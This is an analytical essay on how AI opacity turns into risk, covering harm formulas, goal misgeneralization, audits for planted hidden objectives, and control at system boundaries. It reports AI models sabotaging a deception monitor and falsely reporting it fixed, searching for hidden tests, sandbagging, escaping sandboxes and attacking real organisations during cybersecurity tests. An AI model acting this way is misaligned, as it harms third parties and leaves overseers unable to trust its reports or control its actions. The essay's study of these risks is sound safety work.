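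Inspection probably couldn't reveal a fault in this model, but the other three claims are much weaker. The target is exact, because the National Hurricane Center forecasts where a storm's centre will be, and this can be checked against the storm's observed position. The Center scores its forecasts after each season and assesses the models alongside them. The scores can show particular weaknesses but don't explain them. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), which summarises the results for 2025, reports that official track forecasts in the Atlantic were more accurate than the average for the previous five years, while intensity forecasts did poorly.

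The model's output is also advisory. Engadget's *Google DeepMind is sharing its AI forecasts with the National Weather Service* reports that Google designed the model to support human forecasters, not to replace them. Forecasters can compare its output with several other models, and they soon find out which forecasts were right. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reports that Franklin shared error figures for Hurricane Erin in August 2025, soon after the storm.

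This case supports London's position. The model's long record of scored forecasts is a good reason to use it, and warnings would be worse if forecasters refused to use it until someone could explain it. Rudin's stricter rule would also allow it, because no interpretable model has performed as well. Amodei's concern about deception hardly applies here.

Learning about a forecast error within days can help with the next forecast, but it comes too late for a town that didn't evacuate because the forecast put the storm somewhere else. People in the storm's path depend on forecasters noticing before landfall that the models disagree. A good average record also doesn't prove that the model would accurately forecast a storm unlike any in the historical data.

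An air-quality model shows what can happen without forecasters between a model and the public. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used predictions from the company BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities. Rudin recounts that several other models showed dangerous pollution and that people found their cars covered in ash. BreezoMeter's target was also measurable and its output was only advice, but it reached the public directly, and people could have acted on it within minutes.

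### A simple model of expected harm

The four claims can be combined in a formula:

expected harm = chance of a fault × chance that people miss it × harm per hour × hours until correction

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault, people miss half of all faults before release, and a missed fault does 100 units of harm an hour. The expected harm then grows by 5 units for every hour that passes before a missed fault is corrected.

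| | Corrected after half an hour | Corrected after 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| People miss 50% of faults | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| People miss 10% of faults | 0.5 | 200 |
| Harm avoided | 2 | 800 |

Even if the two systems are equally opaque, an interpretability tool that reduces missed faults from 50 to 10 percent would prevent 800 units of harm in the system that people correct slowly, 400 times as much as in the other. For that reduction, the tool would have to catch four out of five of the faults that testing alone misses. An operator could prevent the same amount of harm by correcting faults after 40 hours instead of 200, without understanding the system any better.

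The formula is most misleading when its factors are not independent. Suppose half of all faults are obvious. Testers miss 10 percent of these, and any they miss last for 2 hours. The other half are subtle. Testers miss 90 percent of these, and any they miss last for 398 hours. The averages are still 50 percent and 200 hours, so the formula still gives 1,000. The true figure is

0.1 × 100 × (0.5 × 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 398) = 1,792

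because the faults that testers usually miss are also the ones that last. This is likely to be common in practice, since a fault that makes no visible difference in a test may make no visible difference in use for a long time. A model that behaves well whenever it detects monitoring would be an extreme case. Better inspection may also help less than the formula implies if it mostly finds the faults that testing would have found anyway.

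Harm doesn't always build up at a steady rate. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, nearly all the harm happens in the first second, so stopping the agent after half an hour is little better than stopping it after 200 hours. Other systems do little harm at any one moment but keep doing it for years. With the original 10 and 50 percent, a fault that does 1 unit of harm an hour for ten years has an expected harm of 4,380, more than four times that of the 200-hour case.

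An average can also hide how bad the worst outcome is. In the example, the expected harm of 1,000 units comes from a 5 percent chance of losing 20,000. A company that could survive losing 1,000 units but not 20,000 should care about the difference.

The chance of missing a fault is especially hard to estimate, because nobody can count undetected faults. One approach is to plant faults. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers can use such exercises to compare methods, but faults that arise on their own may be harder to find than planted ones.

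The formula omits the benefit people lose when a less accurate model is chosen, which is London's main concern. It also omits harm from a system that has no fault in the ordinary sense. For example, an accurate model may refuse someone a mortgage for reasons nobody can give, and Amodei notes that the law requires explanations for some decisions of this kind. Representational opacity is the larger obstacle to explaining such decisions, because an applicant needs reasons expressed in concepts that people understand.

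### Properties that turn opacity into risk

Several authors have proposed lists of properties that make an algorithm dangerous, and opacity is at most one item on each list. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil names opacity, scale and damage. One of her examples is the LSI-R, a questionnaire that prison systems in at least 24 US states have used to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its questions cover topics such as a prisoner's first contact with the police and whether friends and relatives have criminal records. O'Neil argues that these questions count against people from poor neighbourhoods, and that no court would admit such details as evidence.

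The opacity O'Neil describes is mostly concealment. Officials keep quiet about the questionnaire's purpose, and prisoners can't see how their answers produce a score. Publishing the scoring table would remove much of this opacity. Her other two properties belong mainly to the harm term in the formula. A flawed score does more harm if two dozen states use it than if one prison does, and the harm also depends on what the score is used for. When she wrote, Rhode Island used the scores only to choose prisoners for programmes meant to prevent reoffending, while judges in Idaho and Colorado used them to guide sentences. The questionnaire was equally opaque in all three states, but a wrong score could keep someone in prison only where it affected the sentence.

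O'Neil contrasts the LSI-R with statistical models of baseball, which use public data, including results from a dozen or so games a day during the season. Analysts can quickly see where a prediction went wrong and adjust the model. Sentencing models may instead create feedback loops that seem to confirm the models' errors.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, leave opacity off their list. They identify four properties that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

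- Underspecification: people give the system a goal without spelling out how to achieve it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if it had been designed to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and the user might not be able to specify which papers were relevant. Autonomy alone doesn't make a system an agent. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't regard them as agents, because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

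These four properties make a system's opacity riskier, though an agent could have all four and still be fully readable. If nobody has specified how a system should reach its goal, testers have to anticipate many more possible behaviours. If its actions take effect directly, there may be no one to catch a mistake. Long-term plans can delay harm, so people notice it late. Chan and colleagues also warn of delayed harms from many small decisions, and cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

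*The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four properties to describe agents already in use or development. Of the systems it covered in early 2025, 19.4 percent had published a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 percent reported an external safety evaluation. Outsiders therefore had little evidence about how many faults testing would miss in most of these systems.

Wood and Rebera show how much it matters whether a system acts directly by imagining one unreadable threat detector in two settings. In the first, it flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a security officer checks the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. The officer can correct the error without understanding the detector. In the second, the same detector controls a weapon that fires without human approval. Blackman reaches a compatible conclusion in a review of the medical debate, finding the case against autonomous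 black boxes compelling but not the case against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. How much protection human approval gives depends on how far the system's actions reach and whether the person approving them can actually intervene.

The stakes also affect how much evidence people should demand before they accept a model. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* applies the idea to two neural networks that are about equally opaque and learned in roughly the same way from labelled images. One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles. The other was meant to identify sexual orientation from facial photographs, and its developers presented the results as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation.

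Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so the melanoma network's results fit with established knowledge (although the network is accurate only on white skin, so doctors shouldn't use it on everyone). The supposed link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that the network that predicts sexual orientation needs much stronger evidence from outside the model. Such evidence addresses what Facchini and Termine call link opacity, and researchers can gather it without examining the model's activations.

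Sullivan argues that when the stakes are higher, researchers also need to know more about the model itself, because they have to verify that it really uses the patterns they attribute to it. This requirement concerns both representational and computational opacity, and common explanation tools may not meet it. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer. Rudin shows an image for which the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such a map might be good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but it would be very weak evidence for a claim about what a face reveals.

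## How the goal was specified

People recognise a fault by comparing what a system does with what they wanted, so how likely they are to miss one depends partly on how they specified the goal. The table lists four kinds of specification, from most exact to most open.

| Specification | Example | What can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable criterion | A model whose proofs the program Lean checks | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |
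| Measurable stand-in | A coding model that developers reward for passing tests | The code may pass the tests without solving the problem |
| Human approval | A chatbot that developers train on people's ratings | The answers may please the raters and still be wrong |
| Open instruction | An agent with orders to fix a broken service | The agent may do something its user would have forbidden |

Test results are as definite as Lean's, but tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. When the goal is human approval, developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. People may approve of a bad answer, and the reward model may wrongly predict what they would approve of.

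*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) gives an example of an open instruction going wrong. In a simulated task, a model had to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. The service searched other models' outputs for patterns that might indicate deception. The model emptied the service's lists of patterns, then reported that the service was fixed. The researchers had trained this model to commit sabotage, but a careless model could make the same change, and a user who read only the report would not find out.

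Some goals may be impossible to specify exactly. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson examine an argument that almost any goal pursued to the extreme would lead to human extinction, though they take no position on that conclusion. The argument's first premise is that any attempt to specify human values fully will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define formally. This premise is plausible for human values as a whole, but some narrow tasks, such as proving a given formal statement, can be specified exactly.

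### Two goals that fit the same training

Even a correct specification doesn't determine what a trained system will pursue. The objective is what training rewards, while the system's own goal, if it has one, is what its behaviour aims at, including in new situations. An image classifier can do well on its objective without pursuing anything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares the gap between objective and goal to human evolution, which selected for having many descendants but produced people who tend to care more about things such as food and love.

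Suppose an agent starts at the bottom left of a maze and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In every training maze, the cheese is in the top right corner. The agent could learn the goal "reach the cheese" or the goal "reach the top right corner". Both goals lead to the same moves and the same reward in these mazes, so the training record can't show which one the agent learned.

If the cheese is in the bottom right corner of a new maze, and a passage to the top right corner branches off halfway along the bottom row, an agent with either goal first moves right. At the branch, an agent that seeks the cheese continues right, while one that seeks the top right corner turns up.

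An observer who starts out thinking the two goals equally likely will still think so after a thousand training runs, because each run is just as probable under either goal. Suppose an agent takes the turn that fits its goal 90 percent of the time. If the observer sees it turn up at the branch, the probability that it seeks the corner becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

One run in the right new maze is therefore worth more than any number of runs in the old ones.

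*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this experiment to Evan Hubinger, and Langosco and colleagues ran it. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck against a wall fails differently, because it can no longer do anything useful.

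They found the same problem in other games. In one, the agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing. In another, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, but training hadn't established whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, so it is hard to call either choice a mistake.

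*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that always visited them in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, despite receiving negative rewards.

Researchers can tell two such goals apart by running a new test or by looking inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a maze agent with 3.5 million parameters from Langosco and colleagues' work. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. In one layer, whose activations form 128 grids, they found 11 grids that tracked the cheese's position. When they raised one of the layer's 32,768 activations, the agent often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the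 real cheese.

The agent had more than one goal. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese 71 percent of the time. Three measurements of distance predicted its choice with 82 percent accuracy, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby. Saying that the agent seeks the corner would have described it poorly, although this was sometimes true.

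Looking inside an agent still depends partly on how it is tested. The researchers could recognise the 11 grids because they compared mazes with the cheese in different places. If the cheese had always been in one spot, they could not have told a grid that marked the cheese from one that marked that spot. Both methods also require somebody to think of the alternative explanations. The agent in a third game ran to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin had always been. It might have been aiming for that end of the level or for the wall there, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to support the first explanation over the second.

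### Shaping goals through feedback on behaviour

Developers can't yet read a large language model's goals from its weights or write new ones into them, so they have to shape its goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour they like in situations they can test. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that the central difficulty is getting good behaviour in situations too dangerous to test, such as a real opportunity for a system to escape human control, where developers might not get a second try.

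The feedback has to be accurate. If evaluators can't distinguish an honest answer from a convincing lie, they may reward lying. The feedback also has to cover enough situations, which isn't always possible. Developers may be unable to run many training tasks that take months each, and they can't observe how a system would behave after someone had cured cancer.

Failing to meet each of these two requirements calls for a different remedy. The feedback in the coin game was accurate but covered too few situations, and placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Wider coverage wouldn't help a chatbot whose raters prefer flattery, because training would reward flattery in more situations.

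Carlsmith also gives some reasons for optimism. People mostly judge each other's motives from behaviour, without examining their brains, and researchers can test an AI system in far more situations than they could test a person. Bad feedback may also have limited effects, since a model that learned to cheat on its tasks won't necessarily try to seize power. And if a system reliably follows instructions, he thinks it should be fairly easy to write instructions that rule out the worst behaviour. These points are weaker for a system that behaves well only because it suspects a test, a danger Carlsmith also discusses.

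### Models that exploit a flawed score

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent was rewarded for points, which were a poor measure of racing, whereas in the maze the reward was right and the agent learned the wrong goal.

Coding models now provide many examples. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the database where the version-control program git stores old files, and then the whole filesystem for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

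Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. If so, a flaw in an old score can affect behaviour long after developers have fixed it. The explanation fits the results, though it is also fairly normal for a stuck programmer to look through a project's history.

Measured rates of exploitation vary widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 exploited flaws in none of its runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that the rate for DeepSeek-V3, a related model with less reinforcement learning, was 0.6 percent. The 23-fold difference between the two DeepSeek models suggests that reinforcement learning can encourage exploitation, but it comes from one family of models and one set of tasks. The survey warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the tests differ in how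 easily a model can inspect the scoring code and in what counts as an exploit.

Researchers noticed most of these exploits because agents act through readable commands. They can't tell from a score alone whether a model solved a problem or found the answer in a file. But a model that recalled a leaked answer from its training could write that answer directly, and its commands would show nothing unusual.

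### When an exact criterion is wrong

Opacity can be harmful even when the goal is exact. A computer can check a result against an exact criterion no matter how the system produced it, but the criterion itself may be wrong. Suppose a developer wants a sorting program and accepts any program whose output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. If the developer also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program that returns only zeros would pass. The criterion must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

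Anyone who read the empty-list program would see the problem at once. If the developer had trained an unreadable network to sort instead, they would have to find the problem from its outputs. That is easy when the output is an empty list, but much harder when a fault affects one input in a million. As with a Lean proof, people mainly need to understand the criterion.

In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair failing computer systems, some agents deliberately chose a temporary recovery over a lasting repair to pass the checks. Whether a service is running at a given moment is an exact question, but its users also need it to be running the next day.

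Even a correct criterion offers little protection if people apply it only during training. The maze agent's reward was exact and correct, but the agent still went to the wrong place after training, when no one was using the reward to screen its moves. Lean, by contrast, can check every proof before anyone relies on it. The system being checked must also be unable to tamper with the check. In an earlier version of one *Incident-Arena* task, an agent exploited a flaw that let it run its own commands on the machine that graded it.

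Opacity is nearly harmless when the success criterion captures everything that matters, an independent checker applies it to every output, and the system can't affect anything the checker doesn't examine. A proof generator that can only submit text to Lean comes close to meeting these conditions if the theorem is formalized correctly, but most agents do not.

### Audits for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal that researchers had planted in a language model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training:

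1. The model learned from invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for answers that recommend films.
2. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.
3. The researchers tried to make it confess, and trained it to resist.

The planted objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. In the open-model replication, the researchers left five of the biases out of the second stage, and the model exploited those as well. This suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

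*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model and three found the objective. Asking the model directly was unlikely to work, but some indirect prompts revealed information about the biases. One method, having the model continue a third-person text about "the assistant", worked in 11.4 percent of samples, but it almost never worked on the replicated model.

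AI agents have since attempted the same audit. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data helped the most. But developers may not be able to trace a real model's goal to a few documents in its training data.

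In 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents without access to the training data could find a model's objective. The agents succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when they had natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, and in less than 3 percent when they had only other tools. This is good evidence that reading a model's states can help reveal a goal, but at least 85 percent of attempts still failed.

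*AuditBench* found less benefit from examining a model's internals. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs, with ten guesses allowed per run. The best tool, which used another model to generate varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools for reading or changing activations raised success on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but made results slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

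Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of its evidence. When it investigated a model that wrote code to fit specific test cases, one tool pointed to a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. *AuditBench* also includes behaviours that show up in ordinary conversation, so they can be found without looking inside the model. Both points suggest that access to a model's states is of little use without the skill to interpret them, though neither shows that activations are uninformative.

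Auditing is much harder when models conceal what they are doing. Treutlein and colleagues asked a human auditor, working with an AI agent, to find saboteurs among five models. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and the auditor classified every model correctly, although the agent's own summary would have missed most of the saboteurs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which some models deliberately underperformed and others had harmless quirks meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors misclassified most of the models, even with access to activations. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming deliberately.

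In all these audits, researchers planted the behaviour through narrow additional training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. The auditors also knew what kind of problem to look for.

### Hidden goals and hidden plans

Representational opacity mainly hides a system's goal, while computational opacity mainly hides its plan. The maze agent's route is easy to follow, but it doesn't reveal whether the agent is heading for the cheese or the corner. Someone who could read the agent's activations would have a better chance of finding out. By contrast, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew its goal, a high score on their own formula, but couldn't follow its search well enough to see its plan.

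The division is less clear for language models, because a plan can also exist in activations that nobody can read. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, Anthropic's translations of its activations referred to avoiding detection. Computational opacity can also help hide a goal. The maze network had several goals, and the 11 grids were only part of what drew it to the cheese. Someone who had labelled every grid correctly still couldn't know where the agent would go without working out how the later layers combined the grids.

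## How far the system's actions reach

The maze agent that headed for the wrong corner did no harm, because all it could change was its own position in a simulated maze. A similar mistake by an agent that runs a company's servers could be very expensive. Action reach is what a system's outputs can change in the world without a further human decision. Four questions help an operator work it out:

- What can the system change?
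- How fast can it make the change?
- How easily can people undo the change?
- How many human decisions come between an output and its effect?

The answers mainly affect two parts of the expected-harm model, the harm a fault does per hour and the hours before someone corrects it.

### One model in three products

Suppose a company builds three products on the same large language model, whose activations nobody can interpret. A translator turns German documents into English, an adviser answers employees' questions, and an agent runs commands on the company's servers.

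| | Translator | Adviser | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can change | The wording of a document | What employees believe and decide | Files, accounts and running services |
| How fast | As fast as people use the documents | As fast as employees act on the advice | Many commands a minute |
| How easily people can undo it | Easily, if they keep the original | Depends on the decision | From easily to not at all |
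| Human decisions in between | Usually one | At least one | Often none |

Suppose the model sometimes confuses an instruction to keep records with an instruction to delete them. The translator puts the wrong verb in a contract, and a colleague who knows German can catch the error by comparing the two versions. The adviser tells an employee that some old records can be deleted, and the employee may check the company's policy before deleting them. The agent deletes the records itself. The fault and the opacity are the same in all three products, but only in the agent does the fault cause a loss directly.

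Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, whereas organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. The network is equally hard to interpret in both products, but users can do different things with them.

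Whether people can undo a change often depends on how they prepared. A company can restore a deleted database in a few hours if it has a recent backup, but may never recover it otherwise. A backup doesn't help if an agent sends customers' data to a stranger, because the company can't take back what the stranger has learned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats in separate arguments.

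Counting human decisions can be misleading, because a second reviewer adds much more protection when they judge independently of the first. If each of two reviewers catches 80 percent of harmful commands and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent get past both. If the second reviewer trusts the first, 20 percent get through.

### Drexler's argument for control at the boundaries

If reach matters this much, operators might be able to control an opaque system without understanding its internals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the most developed argument for this. He thought it would be unwise to assume that future AI systems would be transparent. But he expected advanced AI to consist largely of specialised components that provide services to people and to one another, and he argued that people could control what passes between the components even if each one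 stayed opaque. The argument has six premises:

1. **A system lacks information that was missing from its inputs, both in training and in use.** It can infer some things it was never told, but only within limits. For example, no system could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that contained no language.
2. **A system lacks skills that are far from its task.** Such skills use up computing power, so a developer who optimises a system for one task and counts the cost of computation will squeeze them out. Drexler compares this to a racing car, which has no room for a busload of passengers.
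3. **A limit on one component also limits the components it supplies.** A component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, whatever code the components use among themselves.
4. **Developers can separate doing a task from learning from it.** Memory is a distinct part of a computer, so a developer can decide what a system keeps when a task ends.
5. **A component that can call a good outside tool will not develop the same ability itself.** Under pressure to save resources, a second copy of the ability would be wasteful. Operators can then see when the component uses the ability, because it has to call the tool.
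6. **The services a system calls show roughly what it is doing.** A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it called a service for making neurotoxins that could be delivered in food, an operator could raise the alarm without knowing how either service worked.

Limits on what an opaque component receives and outputs also limit the information it can pass on. Suppose a component reads employees' messages and sorts each one into one of eight folders. Each choice of folder can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A random password of 12 characters, each drawn from a set of 64, contains 12 × log₂ 64 = 72 bits. The component would therefore have to sort at least 24 messages to pass on the whole password, whatever encoding it used, while a component that writes free text could reveal it in a single reply. If the sorting component never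 received the password, it could not pass it on.

This calculation holds whether or not anyone can read the component's states or follow its steps. Drexler presents such controls as options that developers can adapt with experience, and doesn't claim that any one of them is necessary or sufficient.

### How the argument fares with general-purpose models

The premise about missing skills has become the least plausible. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the model as a general-purpose language model, but one that is "strikingly capable" at computer security tasks. A translator built on such a model would have the same skills, even though translation doesn't require them.

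Drexler's reasoning could still be sound for systems that meet his conditions. He assumed that developers would optimise each system for a bounded task and penalise everything else. Today, they usually train one model on a very wide range of text and tasks, then use it in many products, presumably because this is cheaper than training a new model for each. Drexler expected some systems to need broad knowledge, and argued that a translation system could know a great deal about the world and still stick to translating. But it is harder to rely on this if the system also has the skills to break into computers. A company could still meet his conditions by training a small model only to translate, though its translations might be worse.

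The premise about missing information still holds for private and recent facts. A model can't use a password created last week unless it receives, finds or guesses it. The premise is of little use for general knowledge, because a language model's training data covers so much that nobody can easily list what was left out.

Monitoring a system by the services it calls has become harder. A general-purpose model may already have an ability that Drexler expected it to get from an outside tool, and an agent can write its own program instead of calling a service with an informative name. Many agents also have a command line, which is a single service that can do almost anything. An operator learns very little from a record that the agent used the command line 400 times, and has to examine the commands themselves.

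Developers can still separate an agent's tasks from memory, but they give up this protection when they let the agent keep notes between tasks. If the agent stores those notes as activations instead of text, people may not be able to read them.

The argument still holds for what a system receives, what it can send out and what it keeps. Operators can enforce these limits on a general-purpose model, but they can no longer assume that it is unable to do something just because its job doesn't require it. The limits also have to hold against a more capable system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that in July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

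### When operators misjudge the reach

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills, in environments built by the same outside partner. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the partner's environment left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

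The operators were therefore wrong about most of the four questions. They thought the models could change only a disposable simulation, where every mistake would be easy to undo, but the models could reach the public internet. The models also worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run without a person approving each step.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

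Anthropic also took months to learn how far its models' actions had reached. One of the incidents happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, because its first search had missed some of the tests with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

#### What correct isolation would have changed

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This seems right, since the models used a connection that was already open. An operator could have checked for an open connection without knowing anything about the model, for example by having a script inside the environment try to reach a public website before each run. The check would work equally well for a readable program and for a large neural network.

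#### What greater insight would have changed

Understanding the model better would have helped more in some incidents than in others. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anyone reading that reasoning could have seen the mistake without better tools for reading activations. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might also have helped.

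Mythos 5 is a harder case because it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for the model's behaviour. The company later restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

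A reliable way to read the model's internal states might have exposed this recklessness before the tests began. Anthropic's ordinary pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe. But the tools available in 2026 would probably not have been enough. Even after the incident, when the researchers knew what to look for, they found only weak evidence in the model's activations that its statements differed from its internal state.

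Access to a model's written reasoning made one monitor less effective. When Anthropic gave the monitor the Mythos 5 transcript with the reasoning included, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. A different safeguard, which checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7 percent of the actions of an unreleased research model in another incident, possibly because that run looked unusually like a legitimate exercise.

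#### A case without a configuration error

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AISI, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Because AISI intended the model to have internet access, isolation could not have been the only safeguard.

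AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in these tests. But many useful agents need the internet, so their operators can't remove the risk by disconnecting them. Operators can restrict which sites an agent may contact and which accounts it may use, but within those limits they depend on how the model behaves. Understanding the model therefore matters more for these agents than in a test that can run offline. The misconfiguration explains how the models in Anthropic's incidents reached real systems, but not why they attacked them, and a reckless model could do similar damage with access it was meant to have.

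### The sandbox tests of November 2026

Companies often run agents in a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something placed outside that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

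The researchers tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the models and giving them a way to report weaknesses they found. These simple measures reduced how often the models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent. After a 96 percent reduction, a model that had reached outside in a third of cases would still do so in about 13 of every 1,000 similar cases. These measures don't require understanding the model's activations, though describing the rules works only if the model follows them.

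Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests, its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was less likely than its predecessors to escape sandboxes.

In Anthropic's September tests of ordinary programming and data work, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Results depend heavily on the test, so a rate of zero in one set of scenarios doesn't mean a model will stay within every boundary. Operators also don't know how often their sandboxes have holes, and the incidents earlier in the year suggest they can be badly wrong about this.

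### Systems that only output text

An adviser with no tools seems to have almost no reach when a person reads its answers before acting on them. But if the adviser writes a program and an employee runs it without reading it, the program can change anything the employee has permission to change, even though a person decided to run it.

Text can also change what people decide. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them.

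The effect extended to money in another experiment, where people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity after a conversation. Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. Their belief that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Having a person make the decision therefore offers less protection when that person relies on information from the system.

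#### Persuasive ability and actual reach

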